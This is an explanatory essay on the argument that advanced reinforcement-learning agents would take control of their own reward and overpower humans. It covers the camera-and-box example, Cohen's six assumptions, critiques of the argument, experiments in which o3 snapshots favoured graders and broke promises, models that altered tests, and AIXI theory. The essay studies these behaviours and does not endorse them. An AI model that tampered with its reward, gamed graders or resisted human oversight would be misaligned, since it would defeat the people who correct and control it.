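# Would an advanced AI agent with no equals find a way to control its own reward?

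## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. One of its better-known arguments holds that a capable enough agent that learns from reward will take control of whatever produces its reward, and will defeat the people who try to stop it. According to the argument, the better an agent is at finding plans, the more reliably it finds the best one available, and the best plan for an agent that is after reward is to secure its supply of reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gave the best-known statement of the argument in a 2022 article in *AI Magazine*, "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward". Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, also defended it in a 2022 essay for a prize competition on AI risk and in a long podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input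 Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". They attach conditions to this conclusion, and most of the argument depends on them.

### Reward, policy and reward provision

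Reinforcement learning is a way of getting software to choose good actions without telling it which actions are good. The software, which researchers call the agent, acts on an environment. The environment sends back observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent has to work out how its actions affect the reward and then collect as much as it can over time. The Conversation traces the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a stream of patients so as to cure the most people soonest. In his problem, an action is the choice of a treatment, and a cured patient is a reward. The same general approach later produced programs that beat people at chess and Go.

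A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet, including ones that have never come up, such as someone reaching for the off switch. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions. In the cycle described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy turns the agent's internal state into an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent updates its state before acting again. Learning and planning are both ways of searching for a policy with a high expected total of future reward. An agent's optimisation power is how good a policy it can find for a given goal with the knowledge and computation it has (what counts as the best policy for an agent with limited knowledge is a separate question).

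It matters a good deal whether the agent knows its environment beforehand. Programmers can write the rules of chess into a chess program, but nobody has a program that models the real world. An agent that acts there must therefore learn how its actions lead to reward, and consider more than one possible answer while it learns.

The standard theory takes the reward as given, but in a real machine something has to produce it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Either people rate the agent's behaviour and their ratings are stored in computer memory, or a program computes a number from observations and writes it to memory. In both cases, a training procedure reads the memory and adjusts the agent. The theory places all this machinery outside the agent's environment, so the agent can get more reward only by changing the things the machinery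 measures. But when a general-purpose agent acts in the real world, the computer that holds its reward is part of its environment.

An agent's reward provision consists of the people, sensors, programs and memory that produce its reward. Intervention in reward provision means acting on that process so that reward arrives whether or not the agent does the intended task. Other writers call this reward tampering, input tampering or wireheading. Reward hacking is a broader term that covers getting high reward in any way the designers did not intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares reward hacking to a company exploiting loopholes in the tax code. Intervention is closer to a company improperly influencing the lawmakers.

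### The box and the camera

Cohen's standard example sets aside the familiar problem that designers may measure the wrong thing. In the example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent is supposed to learn which actions raise the number and take them.

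In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen said it is unclear how designers could just tell the agent to make the world better. The agent has its actions and its observations, and he did not see where a sentence of English would enter the program that selects the actions. He thought it might be possible but had seen no convincing proposal. Any other arrangement again relies on a physical channel. In the example, economic statistics sent over the internet would work as well as the camera.

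Every reward the agent has received equals both the number the box displayed and the number the camera saw, so two explanations fit its history. The distal hypothesis is that reward depends on the state of the world the agent's designers care about, which here is the number on the box. The proximal hypothesis is that reward depends on the physical signal, which here is the number reaching the camera. ("Distal" and "proximal" mean far from and near to the agent's computation.) The proximal family also includes hypotheses that reward depends on something else along the channel, such as the number that travels down the wire or the value in the memory cell.

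No amount of ordinary experience separates the two. An agent that weighs hypotheses by how well they predict will multiply its initial odds by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to each new reward, and as long as nothing comes between box and camera that ratio is 1. After a million days the odds are exactly where they started. What would move them is an experiment, and the cheapest is a sheet of paper with a different number on it, held in front of the lens. With made-up figures:

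| Situation | Box displays | Camera sees | Reward expected on the distal hypothesis | Reward expected on the proximal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Paper marked "1" before the lens | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 |

The agent runs the test, receives a reward of 1, and has to discard the distal hypothesis. This result is certain because the reward passes through the camera. The designers intended the reward to reflect the box itself, but the wiring contains no record of that intention.

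The two hypotheses also lead to very different behavior. An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis will try to raise the number on the box, which means improving the world, because the box is accurate by assumption. Cohen allows that such an agent might still seek power to make sure that things go well. An agent convinced of the proximal hypothesis will want to get a 1 in front of the camera and keep it there. It will care about the rest of the world only insofar as it might disturb the camera.

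The danger comes from that exception. Once the paper is in place, the agent can still raise its expected reward by making interruptions less likely. Cohen gives the example of an agent that is already almost certain of maximal reward for the next million years but will still take whatever actions cut the remaining risk from one in a million to one in ten million. A comet might strike the camera, or people might remove the paper. More energy always provides a little more protection, and the agent's goal includes no penalty for using energy unless someone has added one. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* uses a variant in which the camera rewards the agent for human smiles. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens and then has reason to eliminate anyone who might peel it off. The article compares the agent to a heroin addict,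 except that the agent's habit doesn't impair its planning.

The interviewers asked whether the agent might just overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answered that this would not be enough, because someone would notice and shut the machine down the next day. Under any hypothesis about where reward comes from, the agent gets it reliably over the long run only if nobody can cut it off.

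### Six assumptions

Cohen's 2022 essay lists six assumptions behind the argument. They concern "sufficiently advanced" agents, which the essay defines as those capable enough to take over the world if they wanted to. Cohen does not claim that a merely human-level system is dangerous in this way, except insofar as it helps build something stronger. In plain words, the assumptions are as follows.

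1. **The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person does**, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. **It reasons sensibly about what is worth learning**, weighing what an experiment would cost against what the answer would be worth.
3. **It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.**
4. **Testing the two hypotheses against each other is possible and cheap.**
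5. **If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, it is probably possible** for an agent with a rich enough range of actions.
6. **A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal player in a game**, provided the game can be won.

To support the claim about hypotheses, Cohen points to tasks where an agent must learn what counts as success as it goes. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty tries at each, must use its early tries to guess what raises the score and test those guesses. If people can think of the camera explanation, so can an agent that is at least as good as they are at guessing and testing. Critics reply that trained agents may not be pursuing reward at all. This dispute affects everything that follows.

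A rough calculation shows how the second and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent gives probability p to the proximal hypothesis. It expects an average reward of r per step if it goes on serving the box, and close to 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is true and it acts on it. With T steps left, the expected gain from testing the hypothesis is about p × (1 − r) × T, and a test that takes one step loses at most 1 unit of reward. If p is 0.01, r is 0.7 and T is a million, the gain is about 3,000. If T is 5, the gain is 0.015, which is too small to justify the test. The argument therefore applies to agents that plan over long periods, and Cohen accepts that it does not apply to an agent concerned only with its next few rewards. The calculation leaves out the chance that someone sees the test and objects, but according to Cohen, a clever agent can usually find an experiment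 that avoids this.

The third assumption requires only that the agent take the proximal hypothesis seriously enough to test it, even if it favours another. Cohen's own counterexample is a program that has never encountered anything except chess. For that program, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer on the planet and a memory cell inside the computer, so it would have no reason to consider the more complex one. An agent that must already understand cameras and computers for its work needs almost no further assumptions to form the more complex hypothesis.

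One of the interviewers suggested that designers could rule out the proximal hypothesis by holding paper in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as void. Cohen replied that if they mark the rewards void by pressing a button, the hypothesis only needs an extra clause saying that reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. He thought it was worth investigating whether enough such clauses could make the hypothesis too complicated to consider.

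The last two assumptions concern what the agent can get rather than what it wants. In this setting, the "achievement" is gaining enough power to secure the reward permanently, and the "game" is a struggle with people over resources and infrastructure. The agent wants to use the available energy to guard its camera, but people want some of it to grow food.

The essay also includes numerical estimates, which Cohen intended to show that the risk of existential catastrophe exceeded 35%. Cohen deliberately leaned every estimate towards survival. Cohen supposes that at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. Each estimate is Cohen's credence that an assumption fails for at least a stated share of those groups' agents.

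| Assumption | Fails for at least this share of the agents | Optimistic credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | 5% | 10% |
| 2. Sensible learning | 40%; 80%; 90% | 40%; 10%; 5% |
| 3. No strong bias | 35%; 75%; 90% | 25%; 10%; 3% |
| 4. Cheap tests | 30%; 70%; 90% | 30%; 10%; 3% |
| 5. Possible if not ruled out | 10% | 15% |
| 6. Beats a suboptimal player | 1% | 5% |

Cohen's 15% for assumption 5 is his credence that the assumption fails for a tenth or more of these agents, not the probability that a takeover is impossible. He allowed that much because some developers might seal an agent and its operator in a physically closed room for the length of each task, where one could hope to prove that the agent cannot intervene. His 5% for assumption 6 is his credence that it fails for at least one in a hundred of the agents, not humanity's chance of winning. He biased both figures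 upwards, so his actual doubts were smaller. He gave 10% to the outcome in which every agent violates at least one assumption, and his whole estimate came to at least a 39% chance of catastrophe.

Cohen's figure for assumption 6 is low because he takes the assumption to mean little more than that "dangerously advanced" is a coherent description. He writes that someone who finds the description coherent but expects that nobody will ever build such an agent should include that doubt elsewhere in the estimate.

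### The inference as a chain

Put together, the argument has five steps.

1. The agent has a motive to intervene in its reward provision.
2. A policy that secures the reward exists among the things the agent is able to do.
3. A strong enough optimiser finds that policy.
4. People who resist are suboptimal players, and they lose.
5. No comparable agent prevents it.

The argument uses assumptions 1 to 4 to establish the agent's motive, assumption 5 to establish that the policy exists, and assumption 6 to establish that the agent would defeat the people who resist. The essay's list has no separate assumption that the agent would find the policy. Cohen adds this step almost in passing in the interview, as an observation about a sufficiently advanced agent.

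Shorter versions of the argument tend to combine some of these steps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites the 2022 article for the claim that, "under mild assumptions", the policy with the highest long-term expected reward is one that tampers with the reward mechanism. It adds separately, and more tentatively, that an agent with enough intelligence and enough means to act would plausibly follow that policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes a direct claim about behaviour, that sufficiently capable reinforcement learners would likely see an incentive to escape oversight, intervene in whatever determines their reward, and use force to keep control of it. This claim depends on the outcome "being possible from the agent's action space", which is the second step of the chain, and on the 2022 article's other assumptions.

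The same paper explains why a motive to intervene should lead to conflict with people. Cohen and colleagues argue that any behaviour that makes maximal long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over threats to the agent's physical integrity, and people are among those threats. A small intervention that leaves the operators able to switch the agent off would serve its goal poorly. Cohen accepted in the interview that a weaker agent, one that cannot win, has good reason not to try, since anything that looks bad gets it switched off. On this account, the agent behaves dangerously only once it expects to succeed.

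The fourth step depends on who the opponent is. A suboptimal player is one who does not always choose the best move, and in this argument the suboptimal players are people and their tools. The usual comparison is with chess, where a person facing a top program cannot predict its moves but can be sure of losing. Assumption 6 is that the same holds in a contest over infrastructure. It applies when one player is much stronger than the other, and does not settle who would win between players of about the same strength.

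This is why the chain needs its fifth step, and why it matters whether the agent has equals. A comparable agent is one of similar ability that can notice what the first agent does and either resist it or join in. If one exists, defeating the people no longer settles the outcome, because the first agent must also deal with an agent that is not a weaker player. Cohen expects two such agents to reach an agreement that excludes people, but that is a separate claim about what the agents would want, which assumption 6 does not establish.

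## Whether trained agents pursue reward

An agent may be able to take control of its reward and still have no reason to. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, raised this objection in 2022, and Turner titled an essay on it "Reward is not the optimization target". Training scores the agent's actions with a number, the reward, and strengthens whatever computation came before a high reward. The trained agent need not represent the reward at all, let alone want it. *Physics of RL* describes the limiting case, in which the agent memorises a table of good actions for every environment it trained in.

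On this view, what an agent pursues depends on which features of its training happened to coincide with reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. Brown and Young (2026) studied the question more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove the agents' behavior there.

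Critics of Cohen's argument also cite human behavior. The human brain learns partly from its own reward signals, and most people know that certain drugs would trigger those signals more strongly than anything in ordinary life, yet most people decline the drugs. A reader's comment on Cohen's 2022 essay described a monk who foresees that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation but refuses it, because taking it would replace a concern for other people's smiles with a concern for chemicals. The monk has formed a correct hypothesis about where reward comes from, as Cohen's first assumption requires, but does not act on it.

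### Cohen's reply

Cohen answers that an agent cannot do some tasks well unless it is trying to get reward. In chess, if reward has only ever required winning, trying to win is enough. But the agent in his video-game example keeps meeting unfamiliar games, so it has to learn from the reward itself what counts as success. Cohen's critics had suggested that an agent could play as people do, starting with expectations about what usually counts as success and then adjusting them. Cohen thinks this amounts to trying to get reward, because when reward is the measure of success, "find out what causes success and do it" describes the same behaviour as "find out what causes reward and do it". An agent that has learned this strategy from unfamiliar games would at least consider it in other settings, and would find that it works there too.

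On drugs, Cohen denies that people learn their goals from reward alone. Many people remember being attracted to others before they had any sexual experience that could have reinforced the attraction. If evolution wrote many human goals directly into the brain, that would explain why people don't pursue reward at all costs, and their restraint would be little evidence about an agent that has only reward to learn from. Cohen accuses the critics of assuming that the brain is a pure reinforcement learner. The commenter replied that this misreads them, since their account also includes learning by prediction and hard-coded reward circuits. That correction seems fair, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a hard-coded reward circuit produces reward, whereas Cohen means hard-coded goals, which would still motivate a person even if no reward followed.

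The comparison with drugs is weak evidence. Even someone who cared only about lifetime pleasure might refuse heroin, because addiction tends to ruin the rest of a person's life. The agent in Cohen's example can secure its reward without that loss.

A stronger objection accepts that the game-playing agent must model the source of reward, but denies that reward must therefore be its goal. The agent might enjoy games, be competitive, or have an odd obsession with points. Cohen replied that the underlying reason makes no difference. One can predict what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House without knowing his motive, and can likewise work out what follows if an agent is trying to maximise its reward.

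This is true as long as the agent keeps trying, but its reason for trying also determines when it stops. A player who pursues a high score out of a love of winning has no use for a score that no longer measures winning, and putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera produces such a score. The video-game argument shows that a capable agent must be able to treat a reward signal as its target, but not that it will keep doing so once the signal no longer measures success at the task.

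Cohen's agent also differs from most of today's language models in that it observes its reward while it acts, and it keeps learning. A language model in training usually doesn't see its reward, which goes to the procedure that adjusts its weights. The model can only infer from its instructions and surroundings what earns a high reward. A score on a game's screen is part of the task, so a model could pursue it expertly without considering the reward used to change its weights.

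A remark by Pope in Turner's essay complicates the objection. Pope expects that an AI would probably want control of the button that delivers its reward even if it did not care about reward, so that nobody could use the button to change its values in ways it would reject. He classes this as power-seeking, which many different goals would encourage, and not as reward-seeking. The agent would then have a motive to intervene in its reward provision after all, but this motive rests on other premises, namely that the agent has goals that reach beyond the current task and understands that further training would alter them. Unlike Cohen's agent, it does not need a perfect reward for the next million years. It can be content once training can no longer change it, although its other goals may bring it into conflict with people anyway.

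### An experiment on o3

How often real training produces a reward-seeking agent is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer by observing how models behave. If a grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, rewards exactly what the developers want, then a model that cares about the developers' wishes will behave identically to one that cares about the grader's score.

A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it pursues reward. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two training snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it does write often doesn't match its final action. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore tried to change what models believed about the grader and measure how much their behaviour changed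 as a result.

The researchers began with choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. For each belief they wanted to instil, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, that took the belief for granted. One set might describe how OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotes. They then trained the model on these documents as if they were ordinary text. The documents described only what the grader or some other party preferred. They left out how AI models behaved, because the model might just have imitated that behaviour.

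A single belief turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotes may infer that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. So the researchers always set the grader against someone else. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants double quotes and users want single quotes, and another copy on the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

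gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate of double quotes when users want them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers first converted the rates to log-odds so that they could still detect changes in habits already close to 0% or 100%. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law.

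To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always matched the party that the version was trained to please. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

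The researchers then tested four snapshots, from early to late, of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairings of parties and two directions, and ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late snapshots in every pairing that included the grader, while the gap in the other pairings changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but on some others it was weaker and the evidence was mixed. The researchers also examined other explanations, such as later snapshots being better at absorbing documents, and found that none accounted for the change.

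Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with honesty. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the documents swapped these preferences. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then gets a task it can finish only with that tool.

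| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grows from 16 to 78 points. The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate before it had read any of the documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The model's honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, produced the same pattern.

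Two models trained separately by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provide further evidence. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something broader than the tricks.

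The o3 result comes from a single training run of one model family. The snapshots had received no safety training, so the figures don't carry over directly to released models. However, the researchers suspect that safety training might teach a reward-seeking model what graders look for without changing its goal. Most of the tasks were short. The documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked, and some party the researchers left out could influence a model more than the grader does.

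In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the finding. Both results could be correct if o3's training encouraged reward-seeking and Olmo's did not. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their procedure extensively before it worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only mean that the procedure needs more adjustment. It is too early to conclude that reinforcement learning generally increases reward-seeking.

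### When reward-seeking spreads

If some training produces reward-seekers and some doesn't, it would help to know what makes the difference. *Physics of RL* approaches this with a toy model. Each attempt at a task counts either as reward-seeking, meaning that the AI reasons about how to get reward and acts on the answer, or as relying on local habits that suit one environment. Let p be the share of reward-seeking attempts, s the average reward they earn, and h the average reward that habits earn. The expected reward is

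R = p × s + (1 − p) × h

Training can raise R by improving either approach, or by shifting attempts towards the better one. The toy model treats p as a logistic function of an underlying tendency. Plain gradient ascent on R then changes that tendency in proportion to p × (1 − p) × (s − h). The difference s − h is the skill gap. When p is tiny the tendency barely moves, even if reward-seeking pays well, because training almost never sees an example of it. Habits meanwhile get nearly all the practice. Both approaches can eventually earn full reward, so if habits catch up first, the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears. (Reward-seeking can also win without a head start, if the AI gets better at it quickly enough.)

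Training on more environments can change whether reward-seeking becomes common before habits close the skill gap. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and habits take 50 units of training time to close it. If reward-seeking starts at one attempt in a thousand, it would need about 5,000 units to reach half of all attempts, so habits would close the gap first. Now suppose the AI trains on 100 environments at once, and a tendency to think about reward carries over fully from each to all the others, but habits don't carry over at all. Reward-seeking would then grow a hundred times as fast while habits improved no faster than before, so both would take about 50 units.

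| Starting share of reward-seeking | Environments needed for it to win |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 |

These figures are invented, and the calculation holds the gap constant until it closes, but they show the pattern that *Physics of RL* reports. The number of environments needed, called the critical diversity, forms a roughly straight line when plotted against the starting share on logarithmic axes. The pattern also held in simulations where environments differed and transfer was partial, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as habits did.

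Nobody has shown that real training meets those conditions. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help reward-seeking attempts at the same task. *Physics of RL* calls this assumption probably unrealistic, and dropping it would make reward-seeking easier to reach. A commenter pointed out that the model ignores the training effort needed to learn a skill, and that including it could make reward-seeking either more or less likely. If reward-seeking carries over very well between environments and habits don't, reward-seeking takes less training to reach the same performance, and training should arrive at it however rare it was at first. But if thinking about the grader only helps an AI that has already mastered the task, training effort may improve performance more when it goes into mastering the task. The mathematics also isn't specific to reward, so any way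 of thinking that helps in many environments would spread in the same way.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence for the underlying mechanism. According to the report, each batch of training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to its current frequency times its average reward advantage. Across 318 training runs, these two quantities together predicted changes in alignment-related behaviours better than starting frequency alone. This supports the roles of the starting share and the skill gap, but it isn't a test of reward-seeking or critical diversity.

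Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops the approach into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models. They aim to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

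Motives other than wanting reward could do just as well in training. An AI that wants to be the version developers keep and deploy, for example, would also perform well whenever it thinks the result counts. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term fitness-seeking for all misaligned motives that centre on doing well in training and evaluations. It argues that the misbehaviour of current AIs, such as writing the expected test answers straight into a program, is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is not special among these motives, and that it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all. One reason for doubt is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that an exploit is allowed. A model that wants to do as it is told can then use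 the exploit without disobeying, and so score about as well as one that wants reward.

### When the motive can be assumed

It is safest to assume that an agent pursues reward if it is the kind Cohen describes. Such an agent observes its reward, keeps learning what causes it, and chooses actions by the total reward it predicts over a long future. Turner and Pope's objection has little force here because the agent's designers built in the pursuit of reward. It is still an open question whether the agent would settle on the distal or the proximal hypothesis.

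A policy trained without such a design may come to seek reward, but it won't do so by default. The o3 results and the toy model suggest that reward-seeking is more likely if training is long and covers many environments, if the AI can work out what the grader rewards, and if working this out earns more reward than habit does. It is also more likely if the AI already reasons about graders before reinforcement learning begins. Training of frontier language models is moving toward these conditions, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies scale up reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their situation. There is much less reason to expect it from narrow training, or from training in which the intended motive earns just as much reward.

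Even an AI confirmed to seek reward may not want to control how that reward is provided. *Physics of RL* deliberately makes no distinction between an AI that wonders what the grader wants and one that wonders which number is in a certain memory cell. An AI of the first kind might behave well even where no grader is present, by imagining what a good grader would reward. Some o3 snapshots searched for the grading script and read it in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, but reading the script falls far short of taking control of it.

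Cohen's argument also requires an agent that plans over long periods. It doesn't apply to an AI that cares only about its score on a ten-minute coding problem, unless that AI also has lasting goals that further training would threaten.

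## What it means to find the best available policy

Even if an agent pursues reward over a long period, it still has to find a policy that secures the reward, and the argument assumes that a strong enough optimiser will find the best one available. "Best" can have at least three meanings. Under global optimality, no other policy would earn the agent more expected reward. Under relative efficiency, the agent may miss better policies, but it never does worse than the best plan a given observer could find. Under the third meaning, the policy only has to be good enough to beat the opponent the agent actually faces.

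A globally optimal agent takes control of reward provision if doing so earns the most reward. But no physical agent is globally optimal, so the argument has to rely on one of the other two meanings.

### Global optimality

An environment μ gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π in that environment is its expected reward, averaged over time with weights that favour the near future:

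V(π, μ) = expected value of (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …) ÷ (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, γ₁ is the weight on that step, and the weights have a finite sum. A policy is optimal if, after any history, its value is at least as high as every other policy's.

This definition is of little use to an agent that doesn't know μ. Marcus Hutter's solution, which he published in 2000, is a theoretical agent named AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives each environment ν a weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

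Υ(π) = sum over all environments ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν)

As experience comes in, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it well.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same sum as a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It was intended to capture the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with simple environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, and Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states the equivalence as a formal result.

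AIXI compares all policies by definition, so it can't overlook one that would let it control its own reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) considers an AIXI whose reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. A program could simulate that arrangement, so AIXI gives it some weight from the start, and because this is how its reward really works, the arrangement will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some policy would then let AIXI take over the world and maximise its reward, "AIXI would find that policy and execute it".

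A real machine can't do this because AIXI is not computable, so no program can work out its actions in general. This is also why AIXI can't include another AIXI among the environments it considers. Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a computable policy can get as close as one likes to AIXI's score, but their policy stores AIXI's first k actions in a table and then repeats a single action forever. If the agent can receive ten different signals at each step, a table for 100 steps needs more entries than the observable universe has atoms, and someone would have to know AIXI's actions to fill it in. Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that even the score is only asymptotically computable, so a practical test of intelligence has to approximate it.

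### How the answer depends on the prior

AIXI's starting weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. For pure prediction this hardly matters, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, however poor, they define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They then choose a language in which this environment gets most of the weight. In the box-and-camera example, the policy might be to do the task and never touch the camera. If the agent is about 91% sure that touching the camera means zero reward forever, it can expect at most about 0.09 from touching it, while the task brings in perhaps 0.7. So it leaves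 the camera alone. Because it never touches the camera, it gets no evidence against its belief and stays 91% sure.

This agent perfectly maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs, but it never runs the experiment with the sheet of paper. It expects that running it would forfeit a huge amount of reward, so Cohen's fourth assumption fails.

In a result titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter show that whatever language is used to measure intelligence, an AIXI built on another language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. There is also a language in which doing nothing scores close to the maximum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the measure's preference for simple environments.

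These results also qualify the claim that AIXI would find and execute a takeover policy. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of actions it never tries. It could predict its ordinary rewards perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it tried to take control of the camera.

Leike and Hutter consider the languages behind these examples unnatural, although nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Extra exploration can also help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration has its own cost, as Leike and Hutter's survey of optimality standards makes clear:

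| Standard | Problem |
|---|---|
| Best policy in the true environment | The agent must know the environment in advance |
| No other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets this standard |
| Highest Legg-Hutter intelligence | Depends on the choice of language |
| The shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero | No agent can achieve this in all computable environments |
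| The average shortfall shrinks to zero | AIXI doesn't achieve it, and an agent that does must take actions it expects to be very costly |

An agent can even meet the last standard by falling into a trap, where rewards are very low and there is no way out. The best remaining policy is then easy to follow.

### Hardness and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even in a small, fully specified environment, finding the best policy can be impractical if the agent sees only part of the environment's state. Its policy then needs an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. With two possible observations per step, 20 steps produce about a million sequences. If the agent has two possible actions after each sequence, there are about 2^1,000,000 policies.

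We can prove that the search is hard by using a puzzle called 3-SAT, whereas pointing to the large number of policies isn't enough, because a clever method might skip most of them. The puzzle gives a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and it is met if at least one of the three has its named value. The goal is to decide whether some assignment of values meets every condition.

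One can turn any such puzzle into a planning problem. The environment picks one condition at random. The agent sets the variables one at a time, without learning which condition was picked, and gets a reward of 1 if that condition holds at the end. A plan with an expected reward of 1 exists only if some assignment meets all the conditions. So a fast general method for finding the best plan would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method, and one exists only if P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

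But the hard part of this problem is getting the last bit of reward. An agent that sets each variable by tossing a coin has an expected reward of 7/8, because a condition fails only if all three of its variables come out wrong. An agent may likewise gain control of its reward with a plan that is far from the best.

Some appeals to hardness have relied on a more precise claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that any method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the theory of computation, Lance Fortnow gives the new algorithm's running time as a modest factor times

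2^O(n × log log n ÷ √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. Many results showing that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis and have now lost that support, including any exponential bound on planning derived from the puzzle above. Fortnow points out that those results may still be true.

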